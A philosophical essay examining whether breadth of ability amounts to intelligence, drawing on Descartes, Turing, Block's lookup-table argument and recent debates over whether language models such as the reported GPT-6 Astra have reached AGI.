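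Making a model larger comes closest to raising all its scores together. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment in which Google's researchers tested versions of PaLM 2 with about 4 billion to 16 billion parameters on 27 benchmarks. Performance rose with size, though faster on some tests than on others. A realist can say that the larger network has more general capacity. Thomson could have replied that it has more of the small abilities, just as readers can answer more questions on every subject in a bigger library because it has more books.

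## Whether performing well at everything would be enough for intelligence

If a language model did every task well, someone who cares only about generality would have nothing left to ask. A realist might still wonder whether the model was intelligent or more like a library, which could hold the answer to every question without understanding any of them. Test scores can't settle this, and philosophers argued over a version of the question long before computers existed.

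### Descartes and the universal instrument

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and he proposed two ways to tell them from real people. First, he thought a machine could utter words, and cry out when touched in a certain place, but couldn't arrange words to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, he thought a machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but would fail at others, which would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

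Descartes called reason "an universal instrument" because people can use it on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each particular action. He thought it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible in practice though not contradictory, for a machine to have enough of these arrangements to cope with all the situations of life. He took the same view of animals, arguing that although many of them surpass us at something, this doesn't show that they have minds, since a clock measures time better than we can and has no mind.

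The inference depends on the premise that every action needs its own part, and computers made that premise doubtful. Alan Turing explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that one digital computer with enough speed and storage can carry out any computing process with the right program, so engineers don't need to design a new machine for each process. The hardware is already a universal instrument, but the program might still be a collection of separate routines, so Descartes's question now applies to the program.

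### Turing's test as a test of range

Turing was replying to a contemporary who had quoted Descartes, according to *Passed the Turing Test*. He proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing chose typed questions partly because they can cover almost any field of human endeavour. In his examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The game does not test beauty or running speed, which he considered irrelevant.

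Any one conversation covers only a few subjects, so the test's breadth comes from the range of questions the interrogator might ask. Suppose a machine answers 90% of questions convincingly and a single bad answer gives it away. It will pass a ten-question test about 35% of the time, but a hundred-question test only about once in 38,000 attempts. Turing had a much easier test in mind when he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

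The game also tests how human a machine seems, which isn't the same as how much it can do. In Turing's example, the player takes 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gives an answer of 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but he later points out that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. He accepts that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason. He means passing to be enough for a machine to count as thinking, but not necessary.

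The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine would have to write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner asking whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet. The student says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the student answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought Jefferson meant the term "easy contrivance" for devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and doubted he would apply it to a machine that could sustain this kind of conversation.

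Turing also remarked that criticizing a machine for lacking variety in its behavior is just a way of saying that it can't store much. But if a machine needs only more storage to vary its behavior, it could perhaps pass the test with recordings after all.

### Block's table

That is roughly the machine Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

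Block first improves the test by removing the human judge, since people are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block then considers a definition on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" means the definition still covers people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid.

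His argument against the definition goes as follows:

1. A person can type only a finite number of different things in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. A huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. They might do this by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further remark, it finds a conversation that matches everything so far.
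4. This machine can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types, so it meets the definition.
5. But the machine only looks things up, and has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its responses.

Block calls the conclusion psychologism. He claims only that at least one way of producing good behaviour doesn't count as intelligent, not that an intelligent system must work as we do. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds were organised differently.

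The argument depends mostly on step 5, which appeals to intuition. Block supports it with a story in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, moving first in one game and second in the other. Jones looks like a genius until we learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game, a trick he found in a comic book. His moves are just as good as before, but we no longer give him credit. This is a persuasive reason to think that the ordinary notion of intelligence isn't only about performance.

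Someone who cares only about generality can accept all of this. The table is as general as any person for an hour of typed conversation. Block even argues that a similar table could control a robot, since a body can receive only finitely many distinguishable patterns of stimulation in a given time. If his argument works, generality and intelligence are different properties, because a system could do everything a person can and still lack intelligence.

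### Too big to build

An obvious reply is that no one could build the table. Block's rough figure is 10^1500 conversations. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates that an interrogator limited to 500 characters, mostly common words, has about 10^367 possible remarks at each turn. He puts the total for 50 exchanges at about 10^17,500 entries, though his figures multiply out to 10^18,350. Either table would be impossible to build, since the observable universe has room for only about 10^185 cubes one Planck length across, a scale far smaller than any particle.

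Block answers that the table only needs to be logically possible, not feasible, because he is attacking a definition. He is right, since an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what a word means.

The possibility of a memorising machine isn't enough to show that conversation is poor evidence of intelligence. In *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber argues that, because physical limits restrict how much information a system can hold, passing the Turing test can be a statistical proof of intelligence, though not a logical one, and that the difference doesn't matter in practice. In *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines* (2014), he calculates how long a test such a machine could pass, given the age of the universe, and shows that the time needed for communication shortens that limit further.

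Even if a predictable interrogator had only 1,000 likely remarks at each turn, a lookup table covering ten exchanges would need about 10^30 replies. A much smaller table of common conversations might get through a short chat with someone who asks the usual things, but it would fail when an examiner followed up on its answers, as Turing's examiner does.

Ruling out the table still leaves other unintelligent methods. Block suggests that a smaller table plus some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as an ordinary person, since people get bored and misread questions. McDermott replies that nobody has found tricks that come close, and that any technique that could shrink the table to a reasonable size would be a serious advance in AI. This is a good reason to doubt Block's hybrid, but it leaves open whether a technique that did work would make the machine intelligent.

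### Whose intelligence is it?

Another reply is that the credit belongs to the people who wrote the table. If the machine makes a good pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it. Block agrees about this machine, but not about every machine. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a child's is, however much the parents contributed.

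McDermott argues against Block by appealing to the people who wrote the table. If the interrogator is really chatting with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha, this is plainly cheating. In the next case, a crowd of very fast actors records an answer to every possible next remark, and a machine plays the right one. The interrogator is still talking to people, only with a delay. The actors can work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the whole table before the conversation begins. McDermott sees no point at which the cheating stops, so he would disqualify any table that people wrote in this way.

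McDermott then describes how a program, rather than people, could produce the table. Suppose someone has a program that really does think like Aunt Bertha and will run it for only an hour. A second program could work out in advance how the first would respond to every possible remark, and replace its reasoning, piece by piece, with instructions of the form "if the judge types this, print that". The end result is Block's table. No step changes how the program responds, and McDermott can find no step at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes that we can't simply assume the table is unintelligent.

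This argument isn't very convincing, because many things disappear gradually. A man can go bald one hair at a time without any single hair making the difference. A student who works out the answer to every possible exam question and writes the answers on a crib sheet thinks while preparing it, but not while reading from it. Likewise, the program that builds the table has to go through Aunt Bertha's thinking for every conversation she might have, but the finished table doesn't repeat that thinking.

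Block adds that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, with no authors. He thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, and that the authors only explain why it seems clever. We therefore can't use the reply about authorship to decide when a machine's intelligence is its own. This matters for a system that learns from what people have written, since it neither stores a reply to every remark nor works everything out from scratch.

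### What a small system has to do

The size of the table also suggests a better argument for treating breadth as evidence of intelligence. There are 10^200 possible lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, so nobody could store all their sums, but a child can learn to add them from a page of instructions. A system of modest size that correctly adds randomly chosen lists must be using some of the structure of addition, such as carrying.

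Hector Levesque reasons along these lines in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He argues against John Searle, who imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. Levesque replaces Searle's room with one that requires much simpler behaviour, and argues that even this behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities.

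In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. The network first memorised the sums it was shown and did badly on the rest. After much more training, it got nearly all of them right. The researchers examined its workings and found that it was now calculating the answers by turning addition into rotation around a circle. Memorising and calculating both gave the right answers on the training sums, so the difference showed only on new ones.

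A compact system that succeeds across an open-ended range of tasks must exploit regularities in them. Defenders of the behavioural definition could add this requirement by saying that the system must respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. But as Block points out, that is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism.

Block also doubts that the amendment is sufficient. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in your body could give your replies without any such explosion, since it would just keep solving the same equations. Block thinks it would be computing trajectories rather than doing philosophy, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this. This case is less compelling than the table, because the simulation would contain a copy of everything your brain does.

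We also can't tell from a system's compactness how many regularities it exploits. A compact program might contain a thousand neat methods for a thousand kinds of task and no general one. Requiring compactness would therefore rule out the giant table but not Thomson's bundle of small abilities.

### Breadth as a mark of intelligence

Some philosophers build breadth into the notion of intelligence itself. Coelho Mollo (2022), in *Intelligent Behaviour*, counts a system as intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough:

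- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances
- flexible, or able to change appropriately when circumstances are new or uncertain
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has
- adaptive, or able to change appropriately in light of past experience

He draws these marks from definitions already in use across several sciences, and he wants an account that doesn't favour humans, living things or any particular mechanism. "Often enough" is deliberately vague, but there has to be some threshold. Otherwise bacteria might count as slightly intelligent, and calling them intelligent would add little to calling them cognitive.

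On this account, whether performing well at everything would be enough for intelligence depends on what "everything" includes. A fixed list of familiar questions mostly tests the first mark. If the tasks also include strange situations, long projects and learning from mistakes, a system that does them all well must also be flexible and adaptive. Performing well at a wide enough set of tasks then comes close to being intelligence by definition.

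Block's table would pass, at least for an hour. Coelho Mollo sets it aside because the laws of nature rule it out, and because a working characterisation can still be useful even if it fails in contrived cases. This is reasonable for a scientist who needs to decide which animals and machines to study. But intelligence in this sense can't explain why a system behaves well, since it is a description of the behaviour.

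Coelho Mollo treats the question of what explains general behaviour as a separate one. He suggests that very general and flexible behaviour may come from internal representations that a system can store, reuse and combine, somewhat as a language combines words. He thinks this explains only some kinds of intelligence, and only in part. A realist would use "intelligence" to mean whatever explains the behaviour, so some of the disagreement is about whether the word should refer to the behaviour or to what explains it.

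### Being taken for intelligent

In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to have it. People tend to take fluent language at face value and assume that whatever produced it can think. Rapaport worries that ordinary users do this with models that can't distinguish fact from fiction, while some experts are much less trusting. He is right that the danger doesn't depend on whether a model is intelligent, since a patient who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice will be harmed either way.

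Rapaport also warns against dismissing a model because of what it does at the lowest level. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" because they see them as stitching words together by probability without regard to meaning. Rapaport notes that a human brain, at its lowest level, only fires neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that this somehow yields meaning.

But people's readiness to treat a system as intelligent is little evidence of how wide a range of tasks it can handle. ELIZA won over Weizenbaum's secretary despite having almost no range, and it would immediately fail Coelho Mollo's test of generality. A model's internal workings also matter to someone deciding whether to trust it with an unfamiliar kind of problem. If its past successes came from stored answers, they are a poor reason to expect it to succeed on the new problem.

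### Can a narrow system be intelligent?

Descartes would not have counted a machine as intelligent for excelling at one specialty, since he thought its failures at other tasks showed that it lacked intelligence. Coelho Mollo largely agrees. He allows that Deep Blue and AlphaGo may be rational within their games, because they choose winning moves, but he doesn't count them as intelligent. He does think animals or machines can be intelligent to a lower degree if their abilities cover a limited but fairly broad area, such as finding their way around and dealing with others of their kind.

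A rival account judges intelligence by fitness for an environment instead of range of tasks. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) describes a well-adapted artificial system as one that is likely to persist and to replicate or pass on information in its surroundings. To do this when conditions change, the system has to go beyond its designers' narrow goals and change its own. A fixed chess program fails this standard too, because it can't change its goals rather than because it performs too few tasks.

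Narrow behaviour doesn't always mean a narrow capacity. People with locked-in syndrome can barely move, but we don't conclude that they have lost their intelligence. Similarly, a machine might have wide abilities but only ever be given chess positions. We can find out by giving it other tasks and seeing how quickly it learns them, which is Chollet's test. If it never learns any, a realist has no reason to call it intelligent, because it has no success across many tasks that a hidden capacity would explain.

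### Breadth as evidence of experience

People who ask whether a machine has a mind often want to know whether it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences such as pain or the taste of strawberries. Turing thought he could leave that mystery unsolved. Henry Shevlin's *General Intelligence: An Ecumenical Heuristic for Artificial Consciousness Research?* (2020) proposes general intelligence, understood as robust, flexible and integrated thought and behaviour, as a provisional guide to whether a machine is conscious. Shevlin looks for such a guide because scientific theories of consciousness disagree, and many of the tests that researchers use on people and animals don't carry over to machines. He wants the guide to be intuitively plausible, neutral between the theories and possible to study.

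Shevlin's description includes the word "integrated", so anyone applying it has to ask how a system's abilities fit together as well as how many tasks it can do. A thousand unconnected programs in one box could cover a huge range of tasks without meeting the description. Someone who uses "intelligent" to mean only "good at many things" can still call that box intelligent without suggesting that it has a mind.

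In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), David Chalmers took language models' general abilities as some reason to consider seriously whether they could be conscious, because many theorists regard the use of information across many domains as a sign of consciousness. He didn't think there was strong evidence that the models of the time were conscious, and he noted that facts about how a model works, or how developers trained it, might undercut the evidence there was.

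Training on human text is the most important of those facts. People have written at length about their pains and pleasures, so a model that learns from their writing can reproduce the signs of feeling we would normally look for, whether or not it feels anything. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. Human writing also covers nearly everything people do, so a model that learns from it can show breadth whether or not it is intelligent.

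Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a system is conscious, and 90% of conscious systems would show wide abilities. If only 1% of unconscious systems would show wide abilities, finding them raises the chance that the system is conscious to about 91%. If 60% of unconscious systems would show them because of training on human text, the chance rises only to about 14%. The objection therefore makes breadth weaker evidence of consciousness, but not evidence against it. It also doesn't make the abilities less broad or less useful, because a good translation is just as useful however the translator learned the language.

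## Whether current language models are general, and at what level

Researchers disagree about how broad language models' abilities are. Some have argued since 2023 that the models are already general. Critics reply that the models are unreliable, unoriginal or far too slow to learn. But a system could have all these faults and still do a very wide range of tasks, so it matters whether a critic is disputing breadth, level, reliability or the presence of intelligence.

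### The argument from range

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that language models were already general. They pointed to the range of topics chatbots could discuss, tasks they could do, languages they could translate between, and kinds of input they could take, including pictures and sound. They also pointed to "instructability", meaning that a model can do a new task from a description or a few examples. For instance, someone can explain that "equiantonyms" are opposites of equal length and ask a model for some, such as "love" and "hate".

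Their argument depends mostly on instructability. They consider a system narrow if it does only the tasks its engineers planned for, however many there are, and general if it can also do tasks its designers never thought of. This is a better criterion than the number of tasks, which developers could pad. It is also close to Chollet's view that intelligence is about handling what is new, so the argument from range also relies on a system's ability to handle new tasks.

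Their main claim is that the models perform competently at nearly any information task that people can do, can pose and answer in words, and can score. The scoring condition excludes a lot of work, such as deciding whether to trust a business partner, because nobody can quickly score the result. "Competently" was also generous for the chatbots of 2023, which Morris and colleagues rated only "Emerging", the level of an unskilled person.

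Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although it was slow and unreliable. The comparison illustrates well how breadth differs from level, but ENIAC was general in a stronger sense. It could do any calculation, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. A language model may fail at a task however long it runs, and nobody can work out from its design which tasks it will fail at.

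In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The phrase echoes a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also let you solve every other problem in the class. Agüera y Arcas's claim about language is a conjecture, whereas completeness in computer science has to be proved. Musser adds that models can now call on other programs for tasks they do badly, such as a calculator for long division. This makes the whole system more general, but only for tasks for which someone has built a tool.

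### Comparing a model with a person

The most prominent recent defence of the claim is a February 2026 Comment in Nature by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

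According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They say a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, master every task, work the way a human brain does, or surpass people. Dropping these conditions seems right, since no person is perfect or can do everything.

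They then describe three levels of evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
- Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, problem solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the first two levels. As evidence for the first, Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Chen and colleagues don't require a machine to reach the third level, because few people do.

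They argue that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this, so we should credit the models too. But the same evidence can support different conclusions about a person and a machine. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who also credit the models with general intelligence, concede this in their essay. When a person passes a law exam, we assume that they can do much else, but developers may have tuned a model narrowly to the kinds of question on the exam.

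The phrase "a human can do" is also ambiguous. Suppose Ann can do 60 of the 100 tasks on a list, and a model can do 80, including 45 of Ann's. The model is broader than Ann because it can do more tasks, but it fails a quarter of the tasks she can do, so it can't do "almost all" of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. That is plausible if they are comparing the number of tasks, but much less so if the model has to do nearly everything a particular person can.

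### Two meanings of intelligence in one defence

Chen and colleagues reply to a series of objections, and two of their replies depend on different meanings of intelligence.

One objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. One reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent. The reply works only if intelligence means current performance.

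Another objection is that language models have no bodies. Chen and colleagues answer that being unable to move and speak unaided did not diminish the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence at all. This is true, but he could do fewer tasks than before. His intelligence was intact only if intelligence means a capacity inside him, as a realist thinks, rather than how many tasks he could perform.

So they use the performance sense to excuse slow learning and the realist sense to excuse the lack of a body. A defender of the models could use only the performance sense and leave physical tasks off the list, as many frameworks do. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notices a similar shift when the Comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then treats the demand for a body as biased towards humans.

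Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that a generally intelligent system needs agency, meaning that it must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when someone asks it a question, would be intelligent without setting goals of its own. This reply seems only partly persuasive, because an oracle that answers any question differs from a worker who notices that nobody has asked the right one.

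This is a dispute about what intelligence requires, and it leaves the model's range of answers untouched.

The objection that language models "hallucinate", or confidently make false statements, is about reliability. Chen and colleagues point out that people also confidently report false memories. A commenter replies that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. "Completely" is too strong, since Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues predicted models' successes on unfamiliar tasks much better than chance. But they needed a statistical study to do so, which is less convenient than a warning from the professor.

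### Does a known mechanism rule out intelligence?

Some critics accept that the behaviour is impressive but deny that it is evidence of intelligence. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also commented on Daily Nous, cites the giant look-up table as proof that good answers aren't enough to establish intelligence. He adds that we should use everything we know when we explain behaviour. A glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, unless we know that people have been making convincing fakes. We know that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so he thinks such text isn't enough to conclude that the models are intelligent.

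The fruit analogy is a good argument for looking more closely, but it doesn't show what we would find. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a short reply in Nature, goes further and argues that what language models do is sufficiently explained by developers having optimised them to predict the next piece of text. On this view, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no such explanation for their behaviour, but we don't need to attribute it to models.

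This argument conflates how a system came about with how it works. Nanda and colleagues knew exactly how they had trained their small network to add, but they had to examine its internal workings to discover that it was using rotations around a circle. Bergen makes the same point about large models when he tells Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. But every machine's mechanism fully accounts for its behaviour, so this standard would rule out any machine that we understood. It would presumably rule out people too if neuroscientists ever fully explained how the brain works.

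Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Comment's conclusion to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. But functionalists usually care about how a system's internal states interact, so they can deny that the look-up table has a mind. The Comment infers understanding from behaviour and problem solving, which sets a weaker requirement than functionalism does.

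None of these arguments counts against generality in the sense of being able to do a wide range of tasks. If Maudlin and Vannacci are right, the models may be unintelligent and still do everything Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed.

### Breadth added piece by piece

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches and writes about AI, accepts that language models are more general than earlier programs but thinks they are far less general than people. Training on the public web gave them knowledge of many subjects, but he says progress after that became laborious. To improve a model in a niche of healthcare or finance, developers have to find or generate a lot of data about it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. A typical person can handle a wider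 range of tasks with much less practice.

If Ng is right, a model's scores could be a misleading measure of its range. Suppose office work consists of 1,000 kinds of task, and developers train a model on 300 of them. The model succeeds 90% of the time on those 300 and 30% of the time on the rest. Its average across all 1,000 kinds is 48%, but an evaluator who tests only the 300 will report 90%.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the related objection that the Nature Comment mistakes high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. Capraro's summary, quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), is that claims of AGI involve changing the definition of general intelligence, confusing benchmark scores with the ability to handle novelty, and ignoring the fact that different processes can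 produce the same output. Only the second objection is a prediction about what models will do. The first is about what the term means and the third is about whether intelligence is present, and no test of performance could settle either.

The prediction about novelty has had mixed results. One of Ng's examples was that models couldn't reliably use simple websites. OpenAI now reports that GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, and that it completes 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The gap has narrowed, but Ng expected developers to narrow such gaps one at a time. Astra's near-perfect results on ARC Prize's hidden games are better evidence against him, because developers couldn't have trained it on those particular games. A stronger test would use whole kinds of work that a developer had agreed to leave out of training.

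### Strange mistakes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the idea that models must fall somewhere on a line from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows. Since there are countless goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, they think any single number for intelligence would be arbitrary. They also reject the sharp break that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see between narrow and general systems.

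They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside failures few people would share. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that a machine may never go through a stage where it resembles an ordinary person. Anyone who waits for that stage before worrying about superhuman machines could be caught off guard.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account changes how we should interpret silly mistakes. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics have taken this as proof that the program never understood the category. But a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite this study and conclude that an obvious error doesn't, on its own, show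 that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions too.

That seems right for a single error. But a user still has to know when to check a model's work, and strange failures are harder to anticipate than familiar ones. So the argument is a better defense of the models' intelligence than of their reliability.

A single scale loses less information when it compares language models with one another than when it compares a model with a person. Models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, so a model that does better on one usually does better on others. But a person and a model may have such different strengths that a single scale hides most of what we want to know.

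Marcus's question about Astra's robustness suggests that reliability is the central issue for him. He was pleased that the model builds explicit symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, an approach he has long recommended, but he expected it to work best where a computer can check the answers. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attached a similar condition to their own claim in 2023. The two sides agree more about where the models are strong than about whether other tasks should count in judging their generality.

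Huxiu gives an example of that remaining work, a small San Francisco shop that an AI system ran on its own. The system fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in four months. The unpaid rent is stronger evidence of a weakness than the loss, because many new shops run by people also lose money, while the system could easily handle any of these tasks as a separate question.

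### Learning and originality

Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher at the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to take in the whole internet or use so much computing power on simple queries. It would be more compact than a person, have read much less, and learn and reason better. This is an objection to current models' efficiency, though Musser presents it as a reason to deny that they are general. A model can still perform a wide range of tasks even if it needed a huge amount of text to learn them.

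Bach's standard is also much higher than the human one, since he wants a system that learns better than we do. A weaker version is harder to dismiss, because a system that can't learn efficiently has a fixed range until its developers retrain it, while a person's range keeps growing. Huxiu notes that Astra discards the notation it invents for each game and so can't build on it in later tasks. In a job that lasts for months and keeps changing, a system's poor learning eventually limits its breadth too.

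Goertzel, who has used Astra, complains about its level. He told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Even if he is right, Astra may not be able to do everything he can, so his remark is compatible with a system that has a capable person's range and with one that has only half of it. The remark is mostly evidence that he hasn't seen Astra do anything beyond his own level, and people who use it for other work may have a different experience.

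### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. He later said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

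Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that his post also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. TechSpot (2026) notes that Huang had made a similar declaration before, and that Astra trails Anthropic's Claude in some areas.

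Huang's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else, but it doesn't make him wrong. Astra's ranking against Claude doesn't either, because a system can be general without being the best at everything. The bigger problem is that neither executive defined AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and Marcus was plainly right about the missing definition.

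### Which tests had Astra taken?

A week after the release, the AGI Society, a research organisation, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports scores including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems; 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert questions; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. We can't tell from these percentages where Astra is strongest, because the tests differ so much in difficulty that a human expert might score close to zero on FrontierMath.

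The comparison also covers OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a longstanding question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. A solution to this problem would come close to the breakthroughs in Chen and colleagues' superhuman level. But as the AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. A company can have very broad capabilities even if each of its models is narrower.

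Several of the proposed tests had not been run on Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison includes evidence only from earlier GPT models. A system passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something its designers can't explain from its design. That would be an odd test of generality today, because developers can't fully explain how their models produce even ordinary answers. OpenAI also reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. The omission is awkward because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

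The comparison includes ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024) that success at eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and discuss its plot; do the same for a novel; write short biographies without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
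| Expert | Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
| The most proficient people | Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can do eight or more. These odds favour Brundage only if he is more than 91% confident that AI will be able to do at least eight. Developers can't use ten completely separate systems for the tasks, but they may adapt a system to each one at a reasonable cost.

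The pass mark requires both breadth and a very high level of ability. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have only six points, so it would also need two from the last row. Almost no person could do that. Forrester makes a similar objection, and adds that Marcus helped develop the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, and such an adult need not have won a Pulitzer. The bet is a good test of whether AI can match outstanding people in many fields, but failing it would be weak evidence that a system isn't general.

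On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and he wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on them. His claim already depended on a strict reading of at least two tasks. Astra had learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games almost perfectly, though they are simpler than most commercial games, and it soon formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. The terms of the bet are stricter. A system must convert the proofs in all 20 papers, so one that succeeds with 97% of papers would pass only about 54% of the time.

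### What the word is supposed to name

Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived if they mean different things by AGI. The size of the disagreement therefore doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived, contrary to Huxiu's argument that people would stop arguing if it had.

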